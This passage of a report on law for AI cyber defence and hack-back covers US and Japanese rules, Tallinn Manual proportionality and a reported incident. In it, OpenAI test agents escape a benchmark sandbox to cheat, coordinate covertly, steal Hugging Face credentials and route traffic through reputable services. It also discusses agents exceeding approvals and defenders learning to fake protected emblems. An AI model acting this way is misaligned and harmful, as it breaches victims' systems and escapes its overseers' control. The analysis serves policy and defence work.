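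The first of these would apparently have let the insurer delete its own claims from the thief's server. Other exclusions protected intermediary computers, which the bill defined as machines that an attacker uses but does not own or primarily control. A defender could do reconnaissance on such a machine only as needed to trace the attack, and could not intentionally gain intrusive or remote access to it.

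A defender could hardly reconnoitre the hospital's computer without remote access. The definition might also exclude the innocent owners who most need protection, because a machine may no longer count as an intermediary once an intruder has primary control of it.

Before acting, the defender had to notify an FBI task force and wait for the FBI to acknowledge the notice. The notice had to describe the breach, the intended target, and the steps planned to preserve evidence and protect intermediary computers. The acknowledgement confirmed receipt but did not approve the plan. Defenders who wanted an opinion could submit their plans early under a two-year pilot scheme, and the FBI could suggest changes. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society warned that this review might make the United States responsible under international law for private hacking.

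A receipt would be a weak safeguard for an AI defender, because software could send the notice and receive the acknowledgement within seconds without any official considering the target. The requirement of a persistent intrusion might have slowed the defender more, because a single theft lasting a few minutes would not obviously meet it.

The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB4036*. Its supporters reintroduced it in June 2019 as H.R. 3270, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* records that it got no further than a subcommittee. Its protection would have expired two years after enactment.

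### The memorandum of August 12, 2026

Current American policy keeps the ban but lets the government use private companies as its agents. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which President Trump signed on August 12, sets up a programme for companies to conduct offensive campaigns under federal control. Earlier in 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had denied that the administration wanted companies to conduct such campaigns, CyberScoop reported.

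Only private American companies may take part. Each needs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security and must meet standards for technical skill, past performance, security and staff vetting. The rules must accommodate small specialist firms as well as large ones. Officials must review each company at least once a year.

Participating companies can carry out two types of operation. In a surveillance operation, a company collects information by secretly entering a system without its owner's permission. In an effects operation, it manipulates, disrupts, degrades or destroys systems or data. A company may also make commercial agreements with other businesses and use the threat information those businesses collect to propose operations. The insurer could therefore pass its logs to a participating company without joining the programme.

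The targets are foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against the American government, Americans or American interests. The memorandum excludes any group that is an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction. Officials must assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

That presumption matters because many groups are partly connected to states. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes criminal groups that governments fund, direct or coerce, and officials who commit crimes for private profit. CSIS reads the memorandum as forbidding action against any state-associated group, but the White House text is narrower. A gang that takes some orders from an intelligence service but otherwise works for itself remains a permitted target. *The Russian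 hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes how hard it is to separate criminal hackers from the government in Russia.

The presumption lets the programme proceed despite uncertainty, but a company could attack a state's agents by mistake and still comply with the rule. AI agents make such a mistake more likely if a state service and a criminal gang use the same publicly available attack software. Officials must still identify the group as a foreign criminal one, and a classified annex contains further rules on choosing targets.

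Two executive directors, one from each department, run the programme. They must coordinate, review every proposed operation, and give written approval and direction before the company acts. They may not approve an operation that is likely to cause death or serious injury, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. If a company believes an approved operation may have such a result, it must report this immediately. It must stop if it finds it has exceeded its approval, for example by unintentionally targeting an American or a computer in the United States.

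These limits leave a large gap because the published text does not cap economic harm to foreigners who took no part in a crime. Wiping the rented server would also wipe the accounts of forty small businesses abroad, but it would probably not kill anyone and might not amount to a use of force. The directors could still refuse, and the programme must comply with the country's international obligations, but the published text does not require the directors to weigh that harm against the benefit.

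The two departments may require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. The law firm Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* describes the bond as compulsory, but the memorandum leaves the decision to the departments. Aspen Digital compares the bond to those posted for privately owned warships that governments once licensed to capture enemy vessels. A bond may encourage a company to obey its instructions. It does less for bystanders, because the memorandum does not direct any of the forfeited money to them and a company can cause great harm without breaking its contract.

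Lawyers disagree about how much protection a company gets. According to Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack*, participants can legally do things that the CFAA previously forbade. The programme relies on the CFAA's exemption for lawfully authorised activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Cooley considers it unclear how far that exemption covers a private company working for such an agency, and says a company might have to argue the point in a lawsuit. The president's memorandum cannot settle the matter because it cannot override a statute.

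Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, makes the same point about overriding statutes in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). He adds that some existing laws let companies protect themselves because they are not part of the government, and that a company may lose those powers while acting as the government's proxy. Participation could therefore give a company access to foreign systems but narrow what else it may do.

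### AI agents and the programme so far

The memorandum neither mentions nor excludes AI agents. It directs the National Coordination Center, the federal body that hosts the programme, to use automation to streamline the work where appropriate. A participating company could apparently use an agent to draft a proposal or carry out an approved operation. Outside experts have suggested guardrails for such use.

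Written approval for each operation does not settle how much an agent may decide for itself. Suppose the directors approve an operation to disable one rented server, and the agent finds that the criminals have moved to another. A human contractor would probably ask before following them, but an agent might treat the second server as part of the same task and finish before anyone noticed. The company's duty to stop begins when it "discovers" that it has exceeded its approval, so the duty protects bystanders only if the company monitors the agent closely enough to find out in time. Approvals would work better if they listed specific machines and actions, and if software blocked the agent from going beyond that list.

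The directors had until October 11, 2026 to establish operating procedures. On October 15, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and that payment and legal protection for companies were unresolved. The same month, *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* (Bailey, 2026) predicted that executives of the companies able to act at scale would be reluctant to accept such poorly defined risks. The first official progress report is due in February 2027.

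### Japan's public model

In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed legislation on active cyber defence that lets the government enter and neutralise an attacker's server. Specially designated police officers hold this power, and the prime minister can order the armed forces to use it against particularly serious and organised attacks from abroad. Private companies do not get this power. Operators of essential infrastructure report incidents and share information with the government.

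The police may act when, without urgent action, an attack could cause serious harm to life, health or property. They normally need prior approval from an independent commission. If there is no time, they may act first and notify the commission afterwards. When the server is abroad, the police must also consult the foreign minister.

Both countries require official approval for an operation, but the American directors belong to the departments that conduct the operations, and the memorandum requires outside authorisation only where other law already does. Japan's commission has no operations of its own to promote. Japan also has an emergency procedure for cases where approval would come too late, which the American memorandum does not address. However, this means that in the most urgent cases, where mistakes are most likely, independent review comes after any harm has been done. Japan planned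 to have the whole system working by 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how often officials will use the emergency procedure.

### The debate over private action

Supporters of hack-back first point to weak policing. According to the 2017 bill's findings, the Justice Department prosecuted only 153 computer fraud cases in 2015. eSecurity Planet's *President Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Sector Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* cites a White House figure of more than $20.8 billion in losses reported by American consumers for 2025. These numbers are good evidence that the police need help. They are weaker evidence for hack-back, because it does not put anyone in prison and, according to the bill's own findings, better passwords, training and updates could prevent many attacks.

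The argument from capacity is more persuasive. CSIS points out that large technology companies own vast infrastructure and that some have intelligence capabilities close to a state's. But in the Institute for Security and Technology discussion, Jason Kikta of the software company Automox called it "farcical" to suppose that companies could identify attackers better than the National Security Agency. Nick Leiserson, of the institute, observed that companies have long supplied the tools for government operations, but that having them carry out the operations is new. A shortage of government capacity could therefore justify buying more tools and information from companies without letting them take the final action.

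The third argument is speed, which in this programme conflicts with control. CSIS warns that distinguishing a criminal group from a state could take months, by which time the opportunity to act may have gone. Leiserson replies that companies allowed to move quickly may ruin a police investigation, and that the checks that prevent this use up the time saved. AI agents make the conflict worse, because even an hour's review is too slow to interrupt a theft that takes minutes. But the insurer can interrupt it with a block, which needs nobody's approval. Private break-ins would be useful mainly against the servers behind a longer campaign, where waiting a day for a judge or an official usually matters less.

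Opponents of hack-back worry most about hitting the wrong party. Attackers work through hijacked company servers, university networks and home devices, and Raghavan and colleagues warn that an operation against one rented machine can disrupt others on the same hardware. Supporters answer that some tools are more precise, since a booby-trapped file goes off only on the machine that takes it, so the defender doesn't have to guess an address. But if the agent that took the file was hijacked, the trap goes off on an innocent owner's machine.

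Retaliation is another danger. When the FBI and its partners disrupted a Chinese hacking operation known as Flax Typhoon, the hackers flooded them with traffic and gave up only after realising they were attacking the FBI. A private company would not have that protection. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers*, another law firm's analysis, warns that adversary states working with criminals could step up their attacks, including on companies outside the programme. CSIS adds that companies fear for their staff's physical safety if they take on drug cartels.

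CSIS proposes beginning with a small pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. This sensibly limits the damage from early mistakes, and seizing money doesn't disrupt a hospital's computers. Defenders still need to know whose wallet it is, and a group that looks like a minor gang may have a state's protection.

Foreign law is the objection that American reform can least address. Most countries make unauthorised access a crime, and Cooley notes that a contract with the American government gives a company no immunity abroad. CSIS wants Congress to grant participating companies blanket legal protection for an initial period, but that would bind only American courts. If a company broke into the rented server with the American government's written approval, prosecutors in the country where the server stands could still charge its employees. To remove that risk, the company would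 have to get that country's agreement or leave the work to the police there.

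## What international law asks of states

International law consists largely of duties that states owe one another, so a government that breaks into a foreign server may breach a duty to the state where the server is located. Because very few treaties deal directly with cyber operations, government lawyers rely on older, general rules, often with the help of the Tallinn Manual.

### The Tallinn Manual

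The manual is a book of numbered rules, each with a commentary. Jensen (2018), in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, traces it partly to a major cyber incident in Estonia in 2007. In 2009 the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training institution in Tallinn, Estonia, invited an independent group of experts to work out how existing law applies to cyber warfare. Their 2013 edition covered the use of force and armed conflict. The second edition replaced it in 2017 and added the law on the less severe operations that governments face every day. CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* credits the second edition to nineteen experts.

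The project's director, Schmitt, stresses that *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* is "not an official document". Its experts spoke only for themselves, not for NATO or any government. They adopted a rule only if all of them agreed on it, and recorded their disagreements in the commentary. Delegations from more than 50 states and international organisations commented unofficially on the drafts. A rule binds states only as far as it correctly describes a treaty or customary law, which is practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. A government can therefore dispute any of the rules. The manual describes the law as of June 2016, years before capable language-model agents existed.

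A third edition of the Tallinn Manual has been in preparation since 2021. CCDCOE invited experts from around the world to contribute, and Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan worked on the peaceful settlement of disputes (Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual*, 2025). In August 2026, Just Security's profile of *Marko Milanovic*, one of the general editors, still described the project as ongoing.

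Governments have been slow to fill the gaps. Only 37 states have published a position on international law in cyberspace (Khotcholava, 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*). A permanent United Nations forum on cyberspace, the Global Mechanism, began work in March 2026. According to Vihul (2026), in *International Cyber Law Strategy for the UN Global Mechanism*, its members had not yet decided how international law would feature in it. Most governments that deploy an AI defender will therefore have no published position to guide it.

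### Three limits on harm

International law contains at least three proportionality tests.

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law, but that a state may take to make another state stop its own breach or repair the damage. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights involved. Nobody can compare a countermeasure with an injury exactly. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (Margulies, 2020) cites a 1978 arbitration between the United States and France that treated the comparison as an approximation.

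Article 51 of the United Nations Charter recognises a state's right to use force in self-defence against an armed attack but does not specify how much. Customary law limits that force to what is needed to end the attack. CCDCOE's *Scenario 17* reports an emerging consensus that a cyber operation counts as force if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, physical damage, injury or death. Only a grave use of force is an armed attack, so most intrusions by AI agents fall well short of one.

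Once two states are at war, separate rules govern each attack. The *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I, prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The United States has not joined the Protocol but accepts a proportionality rule in war as customary law.

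| Situation | Tallinn rule | Underlying law | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure | Rule 23 | International Law Commission, Article 51 | The injury suffered |
| Self-defence | Rule 72 | UN Charter, Article 51, with customary law | What ending the armed attack requires |
| Attack during armed conflict | Rule 113 | Additional Protocol I, Article 51(5)(b) | The military advantage expected |

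The three provisions share the number 51 by coincidence, which makes them easy to confuse.

### One incident under each test

Suppose the intelligence service of Norvia, an invented country, sends an AI agent into the software of the largest container port in neighbouring Marland. The agent scrambles the loading records, the port closes for two days, and the agent starts trying to get into the software of two smaller ports. A server in a Norvian data centre controls the agent. The data centre also runs the Norvian army's supply system and processes card payments for a third of Norvia's shops.

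Marland has blocked every address it knows, but the agent keeps returning. Marland's AI defender could switch off the agent's server for a week, shut down the whole data centre for two days, or permanently ruin the data centre's machines.

In peacetime, with nobody hurt, Marland must rely on countermeasures. Switching off the agent's server fits the test well because it is temporary, affects little else and stops the breach. Ruining the machines would fail the test because the damage is permanent and far exceeds two days of lost trade. It would probably also amount to force, which countermeasures may not involve.

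Shutting down the data centre for two days is the doubtful case. The shutdown would last as long as the port's closure, but the losses to a third of the country's shops might be many times larger. Lawyers also disagree about whether a state may target the shops. Margulies believes a state may act against civilian networks to persuade the responsible government to stop. In the national statements collected in CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, Denmark says that countermeasures must be directed at state bodies or others whose acts are attributable to the state, though it does not rule out action against private parties in some circumstances.

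Now suppose the agent also overrides the safety limits on the cranes and kills nine dock workers, and is preparing to do the same at the next port. If this is an armed attack, Marland may use force, but only if nothing milder, such as disconnecting the cranes from outside networks, would end the danger. If the agent can restart from any machine in the data centre, Marland may have a case for ruining all of them, even though the shops would lose far more than the port did. The nine deaths help establish Marland's right to respond, but they do not entitle it to do more damage than stopping the agent requires.

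Margulies would give the victim somewhat more latitude. In one example, a state whose defence plant suffers a damaging cyber attack may disable the control systems of several of the attacker's defence plants, but may not destroy the attacker's whole power grid. Margulies would also let a victim add up a series of related small attacks and respond with slightly more force than the total, while other authorities accept this only if the attacks are growing in scale. To qualify for this latitude, the victim would have to take precautions, such as having a second system monitor the first. The extra allowance is poorly suited to automatic defenders, because two defenders that both had it could each keep exceeding the other's last response.

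If Norvia and Marland are already at war, the closure of the port hardly matters, because the army's supply system is a military target whether or not Norvia ever sent an agent. Marland may ruin the machines if the advantage of crippling the army's supplies is great enough to justify the expected civilian harm. It could be great enough just before an offensive, but not if the machines serve only a depot of spare uniforms. If the army's machines are on separate racks that Marland can reach individually, Marland must limit the damage to those machines.

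| Marland's option | Peacetime, port closed | Peacetime, workers killed | Already at war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the agent's server for a week | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Shut down the data centre for two days | Doubtful | Lawful if the narrower step would fail | Probably lawful |
| Ruin the data centre's machines | Unlawful | Lawful only if nothing less would end the attack | Depends on the military advantage and the civilian harm |

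An AI defender with a single proportionality setting would therefore get some of these cases wrong. Which test applies depends on facts that do not appear in network logs, such as whether the country is at war, so a government has to choose the test and tell the defender which limits apply. Until it does, the defender should use only measures that are lawful under every test.

### Why countermeasures belong to states

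A countermeasure excuses a state for breaking a duty it owes another state. A private company doesn't owe Norvia that kind of duty, so the law of countermeasures cannot excuse the company, which remains subject to the ordinary criminal law on hacking. Tallinn Rule 24 allows only the injured state to take countermeasures, and Article 49 of the Commission's articles allows them only against the state responsible for the breach. According to Margulies, a state cannot take them against a criminal gang acting on its own behalf.

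A government can still hire a company to carry out a countermeasure. Under Article 8, the acts of people who follow a state's instructions count as acts of that state. An operation under the American programme of August 2026 would probably count as an act of the United States, because officials approve and direct each one. If the company hit a Russian government AI agent that officials had mistaken for a gang's, the United States would have to justify the operation to Russia.

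Marland must first show a breach of international law. Most lawyers accept that spying is not in itself a breach, so if a foreign intelligence service had only copied the insurer's claims, the insurer's government might have no right to countermeasures. Closing a port goes further than spying, but Britain does not recognise a separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. On the British view, Marland would have to show unlawful intervention in its affairs, which usually involves coercion.

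Marland must also show that the Norvian state was responsible. CCDCOE places the burden of proof on the injured state. International courts tend to require "clear and convincing evidence", while Canada, in its published position, asks for reasonable grounds. A state that retaliates based on an unfounded assessment may itself be responsible for a wrongful act. Brazil points out that attackers can disguise an operation as someone else's, and questions whether the Commission's rules on countermeasures are customary law.

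A state normally has to call on the wrongdoer to stop and give notice of what it intends to do, but several governments accept that it may skip the notice when the matter is urgent. None of them waives the attribution requirement because of urgency, and the Czech Republic insists on it because attackers can fake their origin. In an urgent case, an AI defender can therefore act without warning Norvia, but only after somebody has established that the agent is Norvia's.

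Some governments have also taken positions on when a state may act. Denmark says a state need not suffer actual harm before responding, so Marland could respond to an attempted intrusion that its defences stopped. But Austria says that planting destructive code in another country's networks before any breach cannot count as a countermeasure, so Marland could not hide such code in Norvian data centres for its defender to trigger in response to a future attack.

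Small states may want an ally with better technology to act for them. Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) concludes that an uninjured state may help the victim carry out the victim's own countermeasures but may not take countermeasures itself in support of the victim. Estonia and Costa Rica would allow uninjured states to take such countermeasures, France has rejected the idea, and Canada sees too little state practice to support it. For now, an ally that lends Marland an AI defender takes less legal risk if Marland decides what the defender does.

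When a gang runs the agent, the victim may still have a claim against the state that shelters the gang. Under the principle of due diligence, a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state's rights. CCDCOE's *Scenario 06* treats this as a binding duty, which would let the victim take countermeasures against the host state for failing to act, but Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand have described it as a voluntary norm. Even if the duty is binding, a government that knows nothing about the agent has probably not breached it. A victim should therefore report the agent to that government before considering a countermeasure.

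### When no state is to blame

A malfunctioning agent can do serious harm without any state having broken the law. In some of these cases, the plea of necessity excuses a state that, to avert a disaster, breaks a duty it owes another state. Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense & Countermeasures*, explains that the plea requires neither earlier unlawful conduct nor attribution to a state, and that a natural disaster can give rise to it.

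Under Article 25 of the United Nations articles on state responsibility, which Tallinn Rule 26 largely follows, a state can plead necessity only if its act is the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state that contributed to the situation cannot use the plea.

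Suppose an agent that orders spare parts for a Norvian freight company mistakes the number of Marland's ambulance dispatch service for a supplier's and begins calling it thousands of times an hour. Nobody at the company answers the phone, and the Norvian authorities are closed for a holiday. Ambulance dispatch is plausibly an essential interest, and people may die within the hour. If Marland can block the calls, it cannot plead necessity for switching off the company's server. But if the agent uses so many numbers that blocking them would also shut out real patients, switching off the server may be the only way left to stop the calls.

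Marland's defender would then need to know what else runs on that server. Losing one firm's parts orders doesn't seriously impair an essential interest of Norvia, but losing a hospital's patient records might. Norvia could also object that Marland had ignored earlier warnings about its dispatch system. Even if the plea succeeds, Article 27 leaves open the question of compensation, so Marland might still have to pay the freight company for its losses. This is a sensible result for an innocent operator, and a government should plan for it before authorising such action.

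Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a member of the first Tallinn group, argues in The Cipher Brief's *Existing International Law Applies Online and Offline* that attacks on critical infrastructure could create a state of necessity. Most harm from malfunctioning agents will not be serious enough to do so. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, for example, would rarely threaten an essential interest of the victim's state. Necessity also cannot excuse breaking a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, and many lawyers regard the core ban on force as one. A plea of necessity therefore suits a brief, reversible shutdown much better than the destruction of machines.

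### Targets and precautions in war

In armed conflict, the rule of distinction limits attacks to fighters and military objectives (Additional Protocol I, Article 48; Tallinn Rule 93). An object becomes a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage. Under Tallinn Rule 101, an object with both civilian and military uses is a military objective, so the Norvian data centre qualifies. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines attacks on data centres by both Russia and Ukraine.

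An attacker can also turn someone else's computer into a target by using it. If Norvia routed a wartime attack through a hijacked office computer in a third company's building, the computer might become a military objective even though its owner had done nothing. A hospital has more protection. Under Article 13, medical units lose their protection only if someone uses them for acts harmful to the enemy outside their humanitarian function, and then only after a warning has gone unheeded. A defender that disabled a hijacked hospital computer within seconds would leave no time for the warning.

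Article 57 adds a duty to take precautions. People who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if they learn that it is unlawful. This means somebody must be able to stop an AI defender midway through an attack. A commander who authorises the system to act for a month, with no way to withdraw that authority, would find this duty very hard to meet.

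These duties apply mainly to an "attack", which the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A system does not escape the rules because its owner calls it a defender. But it is not settled which cyber operations are violent enough to count. Rain Liivoja sets out the competing views in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026):

| An operation is an attack if it... | Support | Would erasing an enemy agent count? |
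|---|---|---|
| injures people or damages physical objects | All the Tallinn experts (Rule 92) | No |
| makes it necessary to replace physical parts | Most of the Tallinn experts | No |
| disables a system's functions | A minority of the Tallinn experts | Yes, if the system stops working |
| corrupts or destroys data | Several states in recent years | Yes |

Ukraine has recently adopted the two narrowest views together. Under these views, the rule against excessive civilian harm would not apply if Marland's defender erased a Norvian agent along with years of civilian records on the same server. A general duty of constant care to spare civilians would still apply, but it is much vaguer. Since AI defenders will mostly destroy data and rarely break machines, these views leave many of their likely mistakes outside the main rules. A government can close this gap without waiting for a treaty by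 ordering its forces to treat the destruction of civilian data as an attack.

Misleading an enemy's AI can also harm civilians. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) examines the duties of forces that use such techniques. If Marland plants text that makes a Norvian agent leave an army server and start deleting files at a clinic, Marland has defended itself but also helped harm civilians. It should foresee where a diverted agent may go, and steering the agent into an isolated decoy is much safer than driving it away.

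### Is an uncontrollable agent an unlawful weapon?

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those that use a weapon the attacker cannot aim at a specific military objective or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Tallinn Rule 105 applies the same ban to cyber weapons. An autonomous agent that is too likely to escape its operator's control may fall under this ban, in which case no state could lawfully use it in war, even against a military objective.

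*War Crimes from Cyber-Weapons* lends some support to this argument by comparing cyber weapons to biological ones, because they can spread so easily that nobody controls them. The NotPetya malware, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017, is an example. An escaped agent could be worse because it might choose new targets and methods as it spread, whereas a worm carries the same instructions to every machine.

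International law doesn't treat a weapon as indiscriminate merely because it sometimes fails, as missiles do when they go astray, or because it spreads widely. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached many civilian computers but was built to damage only particular industrial equipment, and the Tallinn experts did not consider malware of that kind indiscriminate. An agent that can reach only a listed set of military machines, and stops when its credentials expire, can be aimed at least as well as Stuxnet.

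The argument is therefore strong against an agent that copies itself, picks its own targets and cannot be recalled, and weak against one that software confines to a few machines. For agents between these two, the law does not specify how likely an escape must be for the argument to hold. A state would need evidence from tests of the particular agent, including tests that give it reasons and opportunities to leave its assigned network.

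Article 36 requires states that have joined the Protocol to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare they develop or acquire, and to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Tallinn Rule 110 applies this requirement to cyber weapons. Under the same rule, every state, whether or not it has joined the Protocol, must ensure that the cyber weapons it acquires or uses comply with the law of war.

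A defensive system that only blocks connections and runs decoys on its own network is probably not a weapon, so it does not need a weapons review, but a system that can damage an enemy's machines probably is a weapon. The status of a system that can only erase data is less clear, because it may depend on the disputed definition of an attack. States would do well to review such a system anyway, since the access that lets it erase an agent may also let it erase a civilian database.

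Reviews suit equipment that stays the same after approval. A defender's behaviour can change when its developer installs a new model or an operator gives it another tool, so a review of last year's version may be of little use in assessing this year's. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei add that reviewers may need to consider whether an enemy can manipulate how a system recognises protected targets. The Protocol does not oblige states to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually cannot check whether anyone ran such tests.

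### Protected signs and deception

Deceiving an enemy is generally lawful in war, whether with a dummy tank or a decoy server. But some signs, including the red cross, may not be used this way, because medics and aid workers depend on both sides trusting those signs. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Wiese warn that an AI defender might learn to misuse such a sign without being told to.

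Kwik and Wiese are concerned about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to score well on a goal. Suppose the goal is to minimise successful intrusions. The system may learn from past data that attackers tend to leave Red Cross servers alone, or find online that the organisation enjoys legal protection. If it can already create decoys that imitate other networks, it could make a military server look like the Red Cross's. They report no actual case, but the scenario is plausible because the disguise would work best against enemies who obey the law.

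Kwik and Wiese read the ban in Article 38 as absolute, so misusing a protected sign is a breach even if the operator neither intended nor foresaw it and nobody was fooled. Posing as an ordinary civilian network is generally permissible for purely defensive purposes. Lawyers disagree about posing as the enemy's own network. Some read Article 39 as forbidding it only in support of an attack, while others think the ban also covers shielding military operations. It is also unclear whether a web domain, a network address or a traffic pattern can count as a protected sign.

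The First Geneva Convention of 1949 also prohibits companies from using the red cross without authorisation, even in peacetime. The insurer's decoy software should therefore have a fixed list of identities it may never imitate. Kwik and Wiese recommend similar limits on the domains, signs and addresses that military defenders can copy. A fixed list is more reliable than a penalty during training, which the system might learn to work around.

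The Red Cross is also developing a digital emblem that other systems can verify. Participants tested it in a CCDCOE exercise in 2025, and work to put it into practice began in July 2026. Kwik and Wiese think a defender would be extremely unlikely to forge its certificates. According to Liivoja, only medical units recognised under the law of war may display the emblem, so many hospitals and charities would remain unmarked. A defender must not treat the absence of an emblem as proof that a system is a legitimate target.

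Perfidy is a narrower and more serious offence. Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by winning their trust in a legal protection and then betraying that trust. In a hypothetical case in CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, a state's hackers kill a commander by sending his insulin pump commands that appear to come from a medical provider. The commands deceive only the pump. In a similar case, the Tallinn experts disagreed over whether deceiving a machine is enough for perfidy.

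White and colleagues argue that a false sign of protection should meet perfidy's deception requirement if it makes a machine hold back an attack. Otherwise, the side whose systems respected hospitals most reliably would be the easiest to ambush and would have a reason to make those systems less careful. This reading serves the rule's purpose better than one that requires a human to have seen the sign. However, it would affect few contests between agents, because perfidy also requires harm to a person, and tricking an agent into a decoy and deleting it there kills nobody.

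### Rules for civilian hackers

Volunteers also take part in wars online, and some may use AI agents. In October 2023 the International Committee of the Red Cross published eight rules for civilian hackers. They must not attack civilian targets, medical or humanitarian facilities, or anything that people need to survive or that could release dangerous forces. They also must not use tools that spread automatically and damage military and civilian targets alike, threaten violence to spread terror, or encourage others to break the law of war. When they attack a military target, they must do everything possible to limit the effects on civilians. They must follow all the rules even if the enemy does not.

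The IT Army of Ukraine said it would do its best to follow the rules, even if that put it at a disadvantage. The pro-Russian group Killnet first refused and then agreed, while a representative of Anonymous Sudan called the rules unworkable. Of these rules, the ban on tools that spread automatically matters most for AI agents. Even in a good cause, a volunteer who releases a self-copying agent to hunt enemy agents, and cannot keep it out of civilian networks, would probably break that rule.

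## Telling hostile agents from hijacked and malfunctioning ones

A defender can usually see what an agent is doing long before it learns whose agent it is, and it may never learn whether anyone meant harm. Many legal rules, including those on countermeasures and on prosecution under the CFAA, depend on attribution and intent. A break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 is an unusually well-documented example, because Hugging Face and the agents' owner both published long accounts of it.

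### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must find and exploit software flaws, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never planned to release. The agents escaped from the test environment and reached the internet through a flaw in a server that supplied them with software packages. Many had tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and they looked for ways to cheat.

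The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the benchmark. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, shared an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

On July 11, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent uploaded a dataset file that made one of Hugging Face's machines return its own access keys. Agents were running commands on such machines later that day. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrative access across several groups of servers. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories.

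Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of the company's security tools had produced warnings, but nobody connected them during the attack. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the security team cut network access. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement, none of which required knowing who had attacked it.

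The agents operated from a sandbox, an isolated space for running code, on the cloud platform Modal rather than from a server of their own. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said a customer had let anyone on the internet run code there, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The sandbox was associated with CyberGym, an earlier benchmark from the group behind ExploitGym. Jingxuan He, one of the researchers behind CyberGym, did not know who had set up the sandbox.

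Other innocent services carried the rest of the traffic:

- A leaked credential gave the agents an account on a storage platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1, where they kept stolen credentials and attack tools.
- A screenshot service opened web pages that the agents had written. Code in those pages fetched data and displayed it, and the agents read the data from the resulting picture.
- A request-capture service, which records whatever anyone sends to a given address, provided more than a hundred single-use addresses.
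- A public dataset on Hugging Face's own site held the agents' commands. Their program on the compromised machines checked it every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same place.

A filter that looks for suspicious web addresses would have missed most of this, because, as noze points out, such services have excellent reputations.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it did not know which model the agents used. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's systems led its staff to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs, but they saw no connection with Hugging Face.

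On July 20 OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

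### Whom a counter-strike would have hit

Suppose Hugging Face's defender had been allowed to disable whichever system the attack seemed to come from. Suppose also that it had traced each step faster than anyone did at the time, since the dates in the table below come from later reconstructions.

| Date | Apparent source | Whom a strike would have hit |
|---|---|---|
| July 10 | User accounts whose leaked credentials the agents were testing | Hugging Face users who had exposed a credential |
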